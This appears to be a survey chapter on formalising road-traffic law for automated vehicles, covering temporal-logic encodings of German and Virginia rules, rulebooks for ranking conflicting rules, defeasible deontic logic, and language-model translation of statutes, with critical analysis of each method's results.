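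Few drivers seem to have ignored the rules in general. The failure rates for the separate rules add up to 65.3%, and 63.4% of vehicles broke at least one, so at most about 2% broke more than one. If the failures had been independent, about 46% of vehicles would have passed every rule instead of 36.6%. A likely reason is that drivers need an open road to speed, whereas those close behind another car have to match its speed.

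So the drivers probably did break the text of the law, many of them mildly. That leaves open how a driverless car should behave among them. Maierhofer and colleagues expect that it can obey the law strictly without disturbing traffic, because it reacts faster than a person. This is plausible if the car is allowed to follow 14 metres behind the one ahead, but much less so if it must stay 65 metres back, because other drivers would keep moving into the gap.

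### Proofs about overtaking

Rizaldi and colleagues had earlier formalised part of the German rule on overtaking in Isabelle, a theorem prover that checks every step of a proof. They distinguish codification, which puts the structure of a sentence into logic, from the harder task of concretisation, which gives each predicate an exact meaning.

The rule has three parts. A driver who moves left to overtake must not endanger anyone behind, must return to the right lane "as soon as possible", and must not obstruct the vehicle being overtaken. They codified it as:

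always ( BeginOvertaking → SafeRearGap )

always ( Merging ↔ SafeToReturn )

always ( FinishOvertaking → SafeRearGap )

Rizaldi and colleagues made "overtaking" precise by splitting it at four moments: when the car first touches the lane divider, when it is fully in the left lane, when it touches the divider again, and when it is fully back in its original lane. "Endanger" was harder to define because German case law allows an overtaking driver to make someone behind slow down, provided that person can do so safely. They therefore interpreted the word as leaving less than a safe distance.

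They then proved that their distance checker returns "safe" exactly when two cars making emergency stops would not collide. In doing so, they found two cases that their analysis had missed, which depend on whether the car ahead stops before the follower has reacted. They also used Isabelle to generate the monitoring program from the verified definitions, which reduces the risk of a mismatch between paper and code like the one that affected the braking rule.

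In a simulated overtaking, the car satisfied every rule except the one on returning to the right lane. The double arrow in that rule requires the car to start merging at the instant the gap becomes large enough, and the car was slightly late. Rizaldi and colleagues showed that it would pass if they weakened the rule to Merging → SafeToReturn. But a car that stayed in the left lane for the rest of its journey would also pass, because the weaker rule restricts when the car may merge but never requires it to. They note that a logic with time limits could relax the requirement more carefully, for example by giving the car two seconds, though someone would then have to decide how many seconds "as soon as possible" allows.

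Isabelle could not help with that choice, or with whether the formalization interprets "endanger" correctly. Using it might have revealed the error in the braking rule, but only if someone had tried to prove that a car at constant speed never brakes unnecessarily.

Other researchers have divided the work similarly. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, adopted the distinction between codification and concretisation after their own legal analysis. *Road Traffic Law Adaptive Decision-making for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022), on Chinese law, makes the choice of thresholds a separate step. This step is necessary because Chinese law also requires an overtaking driver to leave a "necessary safe distance" before returning.

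### Intersections

In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022) extended the method to five rules for junctions, covering stop signs, traffic lights, giving way to the right, priority roads and left turns. They cite statutes and court decisions for the rules and had legal support from Würzburg.

Their stop-sign rule avoids the problem of the car whose only stop was at a petrol station an hour earlier. It does so by specifying where the car must have stopped:

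always ( PassingStopLine(x) ∧ AtStopSign(x) ∧ ¬TrafficLight(x) → once ( for 3 s ( StopLineInFront(x) ∧ Standstill(x) ) ) )

The stop line counts as "in front" only within one metre, and "standstill" means a speed of at most 0.1 m/s. In drone recordings of two German junctions, about 90% of vehicles complied, but this figure overstates compliance at stop signs because most of the vehicles never passed one and so complied automatically. Drivers failed by rolling through slowly, or by stopping on the line or just after it. The three-second minimum is again a parameter, and a driver who stopped completely for two seconds would also fail.

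These rules also use "endanger", but define it differently from the overtaking rule. A car endangers another at a junction if it is in the area where their paths cross and the other will be there within one second, or if it enters that area less than half a second after the other was there. It also endangers the other if it makes it brake, which means that the other is within 15 metres behind it and slowing by at least 1 m/s². Defining a word differently for different manoeuvres is fine, but a programmer who reused the overtaking definition here would get the wrong rule. The junction definition also refers to the next second, which a monitor can check in a recording but a car in traffic has to predict.

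Braking thresholds also vary with their purpose. A driver must stop for a yellow light if braking at up to 4 m/s² would be enough. On the motorway, braking at 2 m/s² already counts as abrupt, and the driver must have a reason that justifies it.

Maierhofer and colleagues assume that the car has a clear view of the junction, and they leave out pedestrians, cyclists, buses, trams and police officers directing traffic. They acknowledge these limits, which mean that a car following only these five rules would not be ready to drive in a German town.

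### Driving by the formulas

The group has since used the rules to control cars as well as to judge them. Temporal logic can provide a planner with a measure of how close the car is to a violation. This number, called robustness, is positive when the car complies and negative when it does not. For a speed limit, it could be the margin in m/s. Such margins are hard to define for predicates like "in the same lane", so Lin, Li and Althoff (2022), in *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates*, simulate many movements that the car could make next and count how often the predicate keeps its present value. A planner that used this measure obeyed the rules more robustly than the human drivers in the recordings. Unlike a fuzzy degree of truth, robustness leaves the threshold where it is and measures how securely the car stays on one side of it.

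*Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Xing and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that repairs a planned path that would break a rule. The program finds the latest moment at which a change can still restore compliance, keeps the plan up to that point and replaces the rest. Across 150 recorded scenarios, it repaired 98.5% of plans that broke the distance and speed rules, 98.9% of those that broke the stop-line rule and 75% of those that broke the priority rule. Replanning from scratch succeeded in only about a third of the priority cases. A repair took 114 milliseconds on average, fast enough for the group to use the program on a real car.

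Some violations are unavoidable by the time a planner detects them. If a car is halfway past a long lorry when it reaches a no-overtaking sign, it can't return to the right lane in time. Huang and colleagues trained a program to anticipate such situations beyond the planner's horizon. They formalised the sign as a duty to be in the rightmost lane, which is stricter than the law's ban on overtaking.

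*No More Traffic Tickets* (Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues, 2025) argues that manufacturers should keep the traffic rules in one explicit, central place instead of scattering them through a car's software. It also argues that operators can avoid liability claims, because a car can fully control its own compliance unless other road users break the rules. The first argument is convincing because a regulator can inspect and correct an explicit rule. The second holds only if the formulas match the law, and a court applying the statute may interpret "endanger" or "compelling reason" differently from how the formulas define them.

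Lawyers have helped to write these rules, but the published tests compare the formulas with how people drive rather than with how judges or prosecutors decide. Zufall and colleagues made the legal comparison for incitement to hatred, and it would take fairly little work here. About 130 of the recorded motorway vehicles failed the braking rule, and traffic lawyers could judge whether each driver had a reason.

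## Driving rules that conflict or allow exceptions

A car that can obey each traffic rule separately may still be unable to obey them all at once. Suppose a van has broken down on a two-way road and fills the lane. The only way past is across a solid centre line, and the oncoming lane is empty. In the style of the German motorway formulas, two rules apply:

always ¬CrossSolidLine

always ¬ObstructTraffic

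The car obstructs the traffic behind it if it waits and crosses the line if it passes. A program that checks both rules reports a violation either way, so the result gives no basis for choosing between them.

Engineers can look for such conflicts before a car encounters them. Westhofen, Stierand and colleagues (2022) describe the pattern in *Towards a Congruent Interpretation of Traffic Rules for Automated Driving*. One rule requires b whenever a is true, and another requires d whenever c is true. If a and c can be true together but b and d cannot, the rules conflict, and someone has to decide which has priority.

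### Ranking the rules

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving car company nuTonomy handled conflicting driving rules. Each rule scores every possible outcome, with zero for full compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. A speed rule might count the seconds spent above the limit. A collision rule might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone still slows down as much as possible. The rules don't completely forbid any outcome, because sometimes every option is bad and the car must still choose one.

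A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-priority rule that x violates less:

x ≲ y ↔ ∀r ( r(x) > r(y) → ∃r′ ( r′ outranks r ∧ r′(x) < r′(y) ) )

Suppose the car should stay 1 metre from the van, and it can wait, pass close to the van or pass wide. The scores might be:

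| Rule | Wait | Close pass | Wide pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockage (1 if the car is stuck) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Missing clearance | 0 m | 0.6 m | 0 m |
| Distance over the line | 0 m | 0.5 m | 1.1 m |

If blockage ranks highest, followed by clearance and then the line, the wide pass is the best option. Both passes rank above waiting because they do better on blockage, even though the close pass does worse on clearance and both do worse on the line. The wide pass also ranks above the close pass. Although it goes further over the line, it leaves enough clearance, and clearance ranks higher.

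A full rulebook would rank a rule against collisions highest. If a lorry were coming the other way, both passes would violate that rule, so waiting would be the best option even without a written exception for oncoming lorries.

Suppose nobody has ranked keeping clearance against not crossing the line. The wide pass is worse on the line, the close pass is worse on clearance, and no higher rule favours either, so the two are incomparable. Both still rank above waiting. Censi and colleagues give a similar example, in which one manoeuvre squeezes past an obstacle without leaving the lane. They see the missing ranking as an advantage because it leaves developers free to choose. Their planner crossed the lane boundary to get round a stationary vehicle when they ranked clearance first, but stayed in the lane and passed closer when they ranked lane keeping first.

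Developers can provably complete a partial rulebook without reversing any strict preference it already contains. They may rank two unranked rules, merge two rules of equal rank or add a new rule below all the others. A regulator could therefore publish a partial order and let each manufacturer fill in the rest.

Rules of equal rank are different from rules that nobody has ranked. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026), which extends the method to uncertain outcomes, gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as an example of unranked rules. Developers can merge rules of equal rank into a weighted sum. If a metre over the line counts c times as much as a metre of missing clearance, the wide pass has a penalty of 1.1c and the close pass has a penalty of 0.6 + 0.5c, so the wide pass has the lower penalty whenever c is below 1. *Risk-Aware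 Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) points out that the usual weighted formulas in effect give every rule equal rank.

Under a strict ranking of rules, no improvement on a lower rule can make up for a violation of a higher one. If the rule on clearance ranks above the rule against crossing the centre line, a clearance shortfall of one centimetre outweighs any distance on the wrong side of the road.

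### Whether drivers agree with the ranking

*The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) tested a rulebook of 14 driving rules against human judgement. People watched pairs of simulated videos showing a car driving through the same traffic scene in two ways, and were asked which was more reasonable. The 65 annotators, who all reported more than 20,000 miles of driving in North America, gave 40,560 judgements on 1,682 pairs from 92 scenes. Experts had written the rulebook without access to these data.

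The rulebook could not compare 118 of the pairs. On the rest, it matched the crowd's overall preference 78.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The median annotator matched the crowd's preference 84.1% of the time. A random forest, a program that learned from the judgements but is hard to interpret, reached 82.3%.

These are good results for a hand-written order, but human disagreement doesn't explain all the misses. Helou and colleagues added a small learned decision tree to handle the incomparable pairs. This combined version was right on 87% of the pairs where over 90% of annotators agreed, compared with 93% for the random forest.

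One mismatch between the rulebook and the annotators came directly from the strict ranking of rules. In one video the car passed much too close to a vehicle on its right, and in the other it strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook placed staying on the correct side above keeping a safe distance, so the first video ranked higher. All 14 annotators preferred the second. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring small enough breaches of a higher rule, which would require another threshold.

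The rulebook's ranking did better than the random forest when the options were hitting a pedestrian or hitting a vehicle. The ranking put hitting the vehicle first, the option 29 of 34 annotators chose, while the random forest's output was to hit the pedestrian. A regulator would probably accept accuracy a few points lower to rule out that mistake.

In *ScenicRules*, a newer paper that uses the same data, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) sorted 19 rules into groups and ranked the groups. Their ranking matched the crowd's judgements 80.9% of the time. When they chose a separate ranking for each scene, the figure rose to about 86%, which they take as confirmation that people's priorities depend on context. But they seem to have chosen each ranking using the same judgements they then scored it on, which can only raise the score.

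A scene in which several pedestrians walk close to the car is a better reason to believe them. The default order made the car swerve to restore the clearance, but most annotators wanted it to hold its course, apparently because the pedestrians had caused the problem. The clearance rule measures distance regardless of who reduced it, whereas Responsibility-Sensitive Safety was designed to determine who did.

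Neither test covers the broken-down van, because none of the rules tested measures progress. The published orders differ on this case. Censi and colleagues' example ranks the blockage rule above lane keeping, so the car passes the van. Chang and colleagues rank progress below staying on the correct side of the road, so their default order would keep the car behind the van indefinitely. They offer this order only as a baseline, and suggest moving progress up for an ambulance on duty.

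Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, asked 18 experts on automated vehicles about a scene much closer to this one. A driverless car is taking a passenger to an important meeting when it comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid crossing, and the opposite lane is empty. The experts consistently put safety first and were more flexible about the law. Across the interviews, several treated obeying traffic law as a moral baseline, while at least one thought a car should break it when following it would increase the risk. The same expert wanted cars to obey the law at roundabouts where local drivers ignore it. Interviews with so few experts can't show how most drivers would rank the rules, but they make it doubtful that "obey the law" has one fixed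 place in the order.

### Rules that defeat other rules

A rulebook can be used to find the least bad action, but it still counts crossing the line as a violation. A court would want to know whether the car was allowed to cross. Defeasible deontic logic addresses that question by combining defeasible rules with operators for obligation (O), prohibition (F) and permission (P). F Cross means the same as O ¬Cross, and P Cross means there is no obligation not to cross.

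Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues (2022), in *Traffic Rule Formalization for Autonomous Vehicle*, used this logic for the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia. Rule 140 forbids a driver to overtake unless the driver has a clear view of approaching traffic and can overtake safely. They encode it as a general prohibition and a separate permission, with a superiority relation that makes the permission win. The same pattern fits the van, if the law allows drivers to pass an obstruction:

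r1: SolidLine ⇒ F Cross

r2: LaneBlocked ∧ ClearView ∧ SafeToPass ⇒ P Cross

r2 ≫ r1

The double arrow means "normally implies", and ≫ means "is superior to". When the road ahead is clear, the conditions of both rules are true and their conclusions contradict each other. The last line makes r2 defeat r1, so the car may cross. Without that line, neither conclusion would follow. If a bend hides the oncoming lane, r2 doesn't apply and the prohibition still applies.

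The duty not to obstruct traffic needs the same treatment:

r3: ⇒ F Obstruct

r4: NoLawfulWayPast ⇒ P Obstruct

r4 ≫ r3

On a clear road, the car may cross to pass the van, so it may not wait behind it. At the bend, the car may not cross, so it may wait. Without r4, the original conflict would recur at every bend.

*Stable Normative Explanations* (2023) explains that the logic also allows exceptions to exceptions. For example, a programmer can add a rule that forbids crossing when a police officer signals the car to stay where it is, and make that rule superior to r2, without changing the other rules.

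The direction of the superiority relation is easy to get wrong. Bhuiyan and colleagues illustrate the relation with one rule that lets motorbikes "edge filter", or ride past traffic at the edge of the road, and another that forbids this to vehicles in general. They rank the motorbike rule higher but conclude that the vehicle cannot edge filter, although their ranking implies that a motorbike can.

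A related proposal cancels a duty when nobody can fulfil it. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) discusses the rule against hitting a car from behind. It argues that there is little value in keeping this obligation once a collision is unavoidable, since engineers can't design a controller to meet it. It therefore rewrites the rule as a duty not to deliberately ensure such a collision. This seems right for assigning blame, but a rulebook is more useful for controlling the car, because a car that is certain to hit something should still brake.

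Bhuiyan and colleagues tested their encoding on 40 overtaking manoeuvres, which they showed to ordinary drivers and experts. Sixteen of the manoeuvres were clearly legal or illegal, and 24 were close to the program's thresholds.

| Agreement with the program | Clear cases | Borderline cases |
|---|---|---|
| Legal or illegal | 85% | 59% |
| Reason for the verdict | 86% | 59% |

They call the results promising and argue that a figure near 50% confirms that the borderline cases are borderline. That is fair, but the figure also means that the program gives a definite answer where people are almost evenly split. Superiority relations determine which rule applies when rules conflict, and most of the difficulty seems to come from terms such as "safely". As with the British Nationality Act program, only a court could settle whether the encoding is legally correct.

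### Exceptions inside a temporal formula

Manas and Paschke (2023), in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, avoid rankings altogether. They start with a German rule on red lights, in simplified notation:

always ( AtJunction ∧ RedLight → StopLineAhead ∧ Stopped )

German law lets a driver cross the stop line to make way for an ambulance. They add this with OR:

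always ( AtJunction ∧ RedLight → ( StopLineAhead ∧ Stopped ) ∨ ( PriorityVehicleBehind ∧ CrossStopLine ) )

A car that moves forward for the ambulance now complies with the rule. The approach is modular because a programmer can attach an exception to an existing formula and reuse predicates such as PriorityVehicleBehind in other rules.

The formula is too weak for its purpose, however. A car that stays behind the line also satisfies it, even with an ambulance waiting behind. Manas and Paschke count that behaviour as a violation, since the driver must give way, but OR only permits giving way and does not require it. A separate rule would have to create the duty:

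always ( RedLight ∧ PriorityVehicleBehind ∧ SafeToMove → eventually within 5 s CrossStopLine )

The 5-second value is invented. The published formula also doesn't limit how far past the line the car may go, so it allows a car with an ambulance behind it to drive straight across the junction on a red light.

Manas and Paschke tested two exceptions, this one and stopping for a pedestrian on a crossing when the light is green. They used one compliant and one non-compliant scenario for each, which shows that the method can work but not how often. Checking a rule took about 2.7 seconds on average, which they think may be too slow for a moving car. They suggest running the check only when something like an ambulance is present.

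### Exceptions that are vague or missing

All these methods assume that someone has already decided whether an exception's conditions are met. Queensland's rule 141 forbids overtaking on the left, with four exceptions. Three of them require that the driver can overtake safely, so a programmer who encodes all four still has to define "safely". An exception for emergencies has the same problem, because it clearly covers an ambulance with its siren on, but it is unclear whether it covers a father driving a feverish child to hospital.

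"Blocked" is imprecise. A broken-down van blocks the lane, but so does the last car in a queue at a red light, which nobody should overtake across a solid line. A street sweeper moving at walking pace is a borderline case. If the predicate is true whenever the vehicle ahead is stationary, then under the winning rulebook above, the car will overtake the queue as well as the van.

The German rule on following distance holds only "generally". Westhofen and colleagues, who worked with a carmaker and a law firm, found that nobody could list all the exceptions this allows, though they could identify some clear ones, such as driving in a convoy. They therefore wrote two tests for each rule, one for definite compliance and one for definite violations. In their example, the violation test applies only above 10 m/s and outside convoys. A car that follows too closely at 5 m/s in ordinary traffic fails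 the compliance test but doesn't trigger the violation test, so the case is left for a person to decide.

Researchers formalised 111 of more than 160 German rules relevant to motorway driving, but only 62% of those completely. The others depended on terms they could define only partly or not at all. Leaving a gap between two tests is more honest than picking one threshold, but a car in traffic must still act when its behaviour falls in the gap.

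A rulebook with ranked rules can resolve conflicts that nobody foresaw, so it may not need an endless list of exceptions. But if the right ranking depends on context, as Chang and colleagues argue, someone has to list the contexts. Their list already includes ambulances, dense traffic and cars with weak brakes, and it has no obvious end either.

People who work on the same rule may also understand its words differently without noticing. Westhofen and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which an engineer trains a car's vision system only on wheeled vehicles, while the lawyer who approved the distance rule thinks a vehicle needn't have wheels. The car might then keep too little distance from a rail vehicle, even though both believe they have implemented the rule. Westhofen and colleagues recommend agreeing on definitions of basic terms, building the other definitions from them, and keeping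 a record that lets a tester trace a mistake to the definition that caused it. In the van example, the lawyer and the engineer would have to agree on what counts as blocking the lane before they could use the ranking.

### Who should set the order

The best argument for writing down priorities despite these problems is that people can then dispute them. Censi and colleagues think that, after a public debate, regulators rather than engineers should set the priorities that concern safety and liability.

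One of their experiments shows why. They gave the planner false information that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. The car could not stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When the rulebook gave avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault priority over avoiding those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane, where the impact would be faster. A manufacturer worried about lawsuits might well prefer that order, though the public might not. Because the order is written down, a regulator can object to it before a crash. The same preference would be much harder to find in a neural network that had learned it from data.

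Explanations generated from rules can expose doubtful reasoning too. *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* (2024) gives an example in which a car hits a tree rather than braking hard or hitting an animal or a street lamp. The explanation lists the rules and priorities involved, including that citizens' lives come first and that keeping the passenger safe means not braking hard. A reader can object that hitting a tree is usually worse for a passenger than hard braking. Putting lives first is reasonable, but the rule connecting safety to braking is mistaken.

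A public debate could not cover every pair of rules. NuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules, but Censi and colleagues estimated that cars in Massachusetts or Singapore would need about 200, which makes about 19,900 pairs. They propose sorting the rules into about a dozen groups, which would leave about 66 pairs of groups to rank.

Even a complete public ranking of the rules would leave some choices hidden in their definitions. Chang and colleagues changed the definition of being on the correct side of the road so that only the centre of the car had to be there, rather than the whole car. The order of priorities stayed the same, but the rulebook's preference changed in 69 pairs of videos.

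## Translating driving codes with language models

People wrote all the driving formulas described so far by hand, which is slow. The Munich group's papers on motorways and junctions together cover 14 rules, and formalizing them required expertise in both law and logic. Language models are trained on large amounts of legal and logical text, so several research groups have asked them to write the formulas. A person would then only have to check and correct a draft.

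*TR2MTL* (Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, 2024) was an early attempt to translate traffic rules into logic with language models. It paired 50 rules from the Vienna Convention and the German regulations with formulas. The prompt listed the permitted operators and gave two worked examples, each of which split a rule into parts, translated the parts and joined the results. With this prompt, GPT-4 translated 73% of the rules correctly, compared with 44% when the examples showed only the finished formula. Every formula from the better prompt was grammatical. The most common mistakes across the models were wrong connectives, followed by wrong predicates. For example, one rule applies "at roundabouts and crossroads", but its formula needs OR because a car can't be at both at once.

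Manas and colleagues made some of the rules easier to translate by rewording them first. German law allows drivers to go only as fast as they can while keeping the vehicle under control. They found "under control" too ambiguous, so they replaced phrases like it with more concrete ones, such as a speed below the maximum limit. A car doing 95 km/h on an icy road with a limit of 100 obeys the reworded rule but probably breaks the law, so even a perfect translation of that rule would misstate the law.

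### Well formed, consistent and faithful

A translated rule can be checked separately for whether the formula is well formed, whether it is consistent with the other rules, and whether it means what the law means.

A parser can check whether a formula is well formed, meaning that it follows the grammar of the logic. Models now do well on this test, but passing it is little evidence that a formula has the right meaning. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), a system built for such translations produced well-formed output 93.7% of the time, but only 27.8% of its formulas were equivalent to the reference. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o, a much older model than today's best, got 49 of 112 aerospace requirements right. In one case, it wrongly required an output at the moment a system entered a mode, which the original requirement did not.

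A program can also test whether rules conflict by searching for a sequence of events that satisfies all of them. For the broken-down van, no sequence satisfies both original rules, so the program would detect the conflict.

A program can compare a formula only with another formal version of the statute, and because the statute is in English, somebody must interpret it to write that version. A language model can offer an interpretation, but that interpretation may contain the same mistake as the formula. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) warns that checking an unsafe plan against a wrong formula can find no violation, which gives false assurance.

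One partial solution is to write the rule in two forms and check that they agree. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules* for a Chinese rule against continuous lane changes. They took the rule to ban changing lanes twice in the same direction within 10 seconds, a threshold they chose themselves. They wrote it as a temporal formula and as a state machine, a diagram of the situations a car can be in and the moves between them. A program compared the two for every possible sequence of lane changes over 25 seconds, covering about 16.7 million states, and found no difference.

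Wan and colleagues also listed properties that the formula should have, such as allowing a driver to go left, right and left again. A simpler formula that banned any repeated change in the same direction within 10 seconds failed both this test and the comparison with the state machine. A similar list for the German braking rule, with an entry for a car at steady speed, would have revealed the misplaced implication in its formula.

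But some people would say that a driver who weaves left, right and left within 10 seconds is changing lanes continuously. This is legal under both the formula and the state machine because the same researchers made that decision for both. Wan and colleagues use "consistency" to mean that the formula matches the text of the law, but their program shows only that the two formal versions match each other. They accept that they can't guarantee the state machine is right, though they think a person can easily compare the diagram with the law.

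### The Virginia driving code

In *NEUROSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) tried a much larger translation. Earlier researchers had found that 114 of 207 numbered sections of Virginia's driving code apply to automated driving, but had written formulas for only six. Saha and colleagues used their system, NeuroSTAR, on the other 108, which average 273 words each.

The formulas needed a vocabulary. Saha and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the driving laws and the six existing formulas, and it proposed 352 predicates, such as "the car has stopped". NeuroSTAR then works in rounds:

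1. Two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5, each write two formulas for a section, one with a setting that favours predictable output and one with a setting that favours variety.
2. A program checks the grammar and the vocabulary, and sends faulty formulas back for repair.
3. Another program turns each formula into an automaton, a simple machine that accepts or rejects a sequence of events. By comparing the automata, it finds sequences on which the formulas disagree.
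4. Kimi K2.5, now acting as a judge, decides whether each of these sequences fits the English text.
5. The models receive the judge's decisions and all four formulas, and try again.

The process ends when at least three formulas need little correction and the most central of them is close enough to another, or when all four formulas are equivalent.

The disagreements are useful because judging one specific case is easier than judging a whole formula. In one test set, a robot is told to go first to A, then to B, and to stay there. One formula might forbid any visit to B before A, while another allows it. Only the second formula allows the sequence B, A, B, so the judge just has to decide whether the robot may visit B first. Even then, the English may not settle the question. The test set's answer key allowed the early visit, but Saha and colleagues thought "first" ruled it out, and they created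 a stricter version of the test set without such sentences.

On two such stricter sets of short instructions, 96.4% and 100% of NeuroSTAR's formulas were equivalent to the reference. With an ordinary prompt, the same models reached 93.4% and 97.4%, so the rounds of comparison added little on these sets. The Virginia code is harder to translate. The models' initial formulas all had the same meaning for 87% of the short instructions in one realistic test set, but for only 25% of the Virginia sections.

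NeuroSTAR settled on a formula for 107 of the 108 sections. One of these was true of every possible sequence, so no driver could break it. The remaining 106 had no reference formulas, so Saha and colleagues used a weaker test. A program found one of the shortest sequences that broke each formula. Two of the authors judged whether that sequence also broke the law, and a third resolved disagreements. The sequence broke the law for 89 of the 106 formulas, or 84%.

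The 84% figure is closer to an upper limit on the share of correct formulas than an estimate of it. A correct formula should pass the test, since only illegal behaviour can break it, but an incomplete one can pass too. If a section creates ten offences and the formula covers only one, the program will produce an example of that one, and the formula can pass. However, some of the 17 failures may be correct, because the authors accepted a violation only when they were sure.

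The section on aggressive driving shows how little a formula needs to pass. It lists several kinds of conduct, including speeding, following too closely and ignoring lane markings. NeuroSTAR's formula was:

always ¬AggressiveDriving

The shortest way to violate the formula is a single moment of aggressive driving, which also violates the legal section. But the formula leaves the whole legal definition of aggressive driving to whoever decides when AggressiveDriving is true. Saha and colleagues consider missing vocabulary the main limitation of their results, and distances, speeds and named roads often disappeared from the formulas because of it.

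Agreement between the models doesn't prove that they read the driving code correctly, because they can make the same mistake. Kimi K2.5 also judged disagreements involving its own formulas. Saha and colleagues accept the risk of shared mistakes because they found the models much less likely to agree on a wrong formula than on a right one.

### One section from English to formula

Section 46.2-829 of the Code of Virginia requires drivers to pull over for an emergency vehicle. Saha and colleagues present NeuroSTAR's formula for it as a representative example of the system's strengths. With shorter names, it is:

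always ( Signalling ∧ ¬Officer → eventually ( PulledOver ∧ ( ( PulledOver until Released ) ∨ always PulledOver ) ) )

Signalling means an emergency vehicle is approaching with its lights and siren on. PulledOver means the car has stopped away from a junction, on the shoulder or in the rightmost lane. Released means Signalling has ended or an officer is directing traffic. "p until q" means that q becomes true at some point and p holds up to then. The last part of the formula covers recordings that end before the emergency vehicle has passed.

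The structure follows the statute closely, but nearly every phrase required a choice.

| Words in the statute | In the formula | Effect of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| "approach" | approaching | no distance, and no answer for a vehicle beyond a central barrier |
| "siren, exhaust whistle, or air horn" | siren on | the others count only if the predicate's definition includes them |
| "as quickly as traffic and other highway conditions permit" | eventually | no deadline |
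| "nearest edge of the roadway" | shoulder or rightmost lane | the left-hand kerb of a one-way street does not count |
| "clear of any intersection" | not at a junction | no minimum distance from the junction |
| "unless otherwise directed" by an officer | no officer directing traffic | an officer's presence removes the duty, whatever the officer signals |
| "until the emergency vehicle has passed" | until Signalling ends or an officer directs traffic | switching off the siren also releases the driver |

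The most serious problem with the formula is the word "eventually". Suppose a driver ignores an ambulance until it squeezes past, and five minutes later parks in the rightmost lane, away from a junction. PulledOver is then true, and Released is true because the ambulance has gone, so the formula counts the driver as having complied. The formula can also be too strict, because if the recording ends one second after the siren starts, a driver who had no time to pull over is counted as having broken the rule.

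The test on the Virginia formulas could not have revealed the parking loophole, because it examined only behaviour that a formula forbids. It would also need examples of behaviour that the formula allows, which Saha and colleagues suggest adding.

A corrected version would have to require the driver to pull over promptly, before the ambulance passes. But the statute's phrase about traffic conditions doesn't include a number. Five seconds may be plenty on an empty road but impossible in a traffic jam, so a person would still have to choose a time limit or define what the conditions permit.

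### How much the English already settles

Results also depend on how much of this interpretation somebody has done before the model starts. In October 2026, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* with 18 tasks, each described both briefly and in detail. They used ordinary Boolean logic, which does not represent time, and scored each formula by F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of situations allowed by the model's formula that the reference also allows, and recall is the share of situations allowed by the reference that the model's formula also allows.

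F1 averaged 0.33 with the brief descriptions and 0.46 with the detailed ones across a range of open-weight models and output formats. A slightly larger share of formulas had syntax errors with the detailed descriptions, so the improvement was in the formulas' meaning.

One of the driving tasks shows what the extra detail contributes. The brief description says that the car can move forward exactly when it is allowed to proceed and the road ahead is clear. The detailed one spells out a rule equivalent to:

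Forward ↔ ( GreenLight ∨ CanFollow ∨ RoadClear ) ∧ ¬( RedLight ∨ TrafficSign ∨ Obstacle )

CanFollow means that the car can follow the vehicle ahead. Someone who had only the brief description might reasonably write "GreenLight AND RoadClear", which would keep the car waiting forever on a road without traffic lights. The detailed description already specifies the conditions and how to combine them, so the model has little left to do except write them in logical notation. Both versions came with a complete list of variables, so the gap in vocabulary that affected the Virginia formulas did not arise.

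The strongest model tested, gpt-oss-120b, produced a formula equivalent to the reference on 16 of the 18 tasks when given the detailed descriptions and run with its best settings. The tested models are well behind the best current ones, which might produce the intended rule more often. But when a brief description fits several rules, choosing one still means guessing what its author wanted. Statutes are often written like the brief descriptions, sometimes deliberately.

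### How many rules a program can enforce

Research on AI agents, which use language models to carry out tasks with software tools, gives a rough measure of how many written rules a program can enforce. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (April 2026), Hong, She and colleagues examined the safety and security requirements for three benchmarks. They counted a requirement as enforceable if ordinary code could guarantee it, for example by refusing to cancel a flight that has already departed.

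| Type of agent | Requirements | Enforceable by code |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 51 | 42 |
| In-car voice assistant | 18 | 17 |
| Medical records assistant | 57 | 34 |
| Total | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Only five of the 93 needed temporal logic or a way to track where information goes. The rest needed only simple checks, usually on the request the agent sends to a tool. These checks are easy because the system already holds the relevant facts, such as who owns a ticket. Such facts are more like the dates and birthplaces in the British Nationality Act than a standard like "as quickly as conditions permit".

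The 74% probably overstates the share of rules in general that code could enforce. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks, found only seven with requirements precise enough to verify, and took two of their three benchmarks from those seven. For the medical assistant, they had language models write the requirements and told them to make the rules verifiable, but only 60% were enforceable.

The other 26% fell into four groups, including those about tone and style (such as staying neutral with a patient), not making up information, and following a procedure in a set order. Hong and colleagues think code could enforce some of the procedures if developers split the agent into separate stages.

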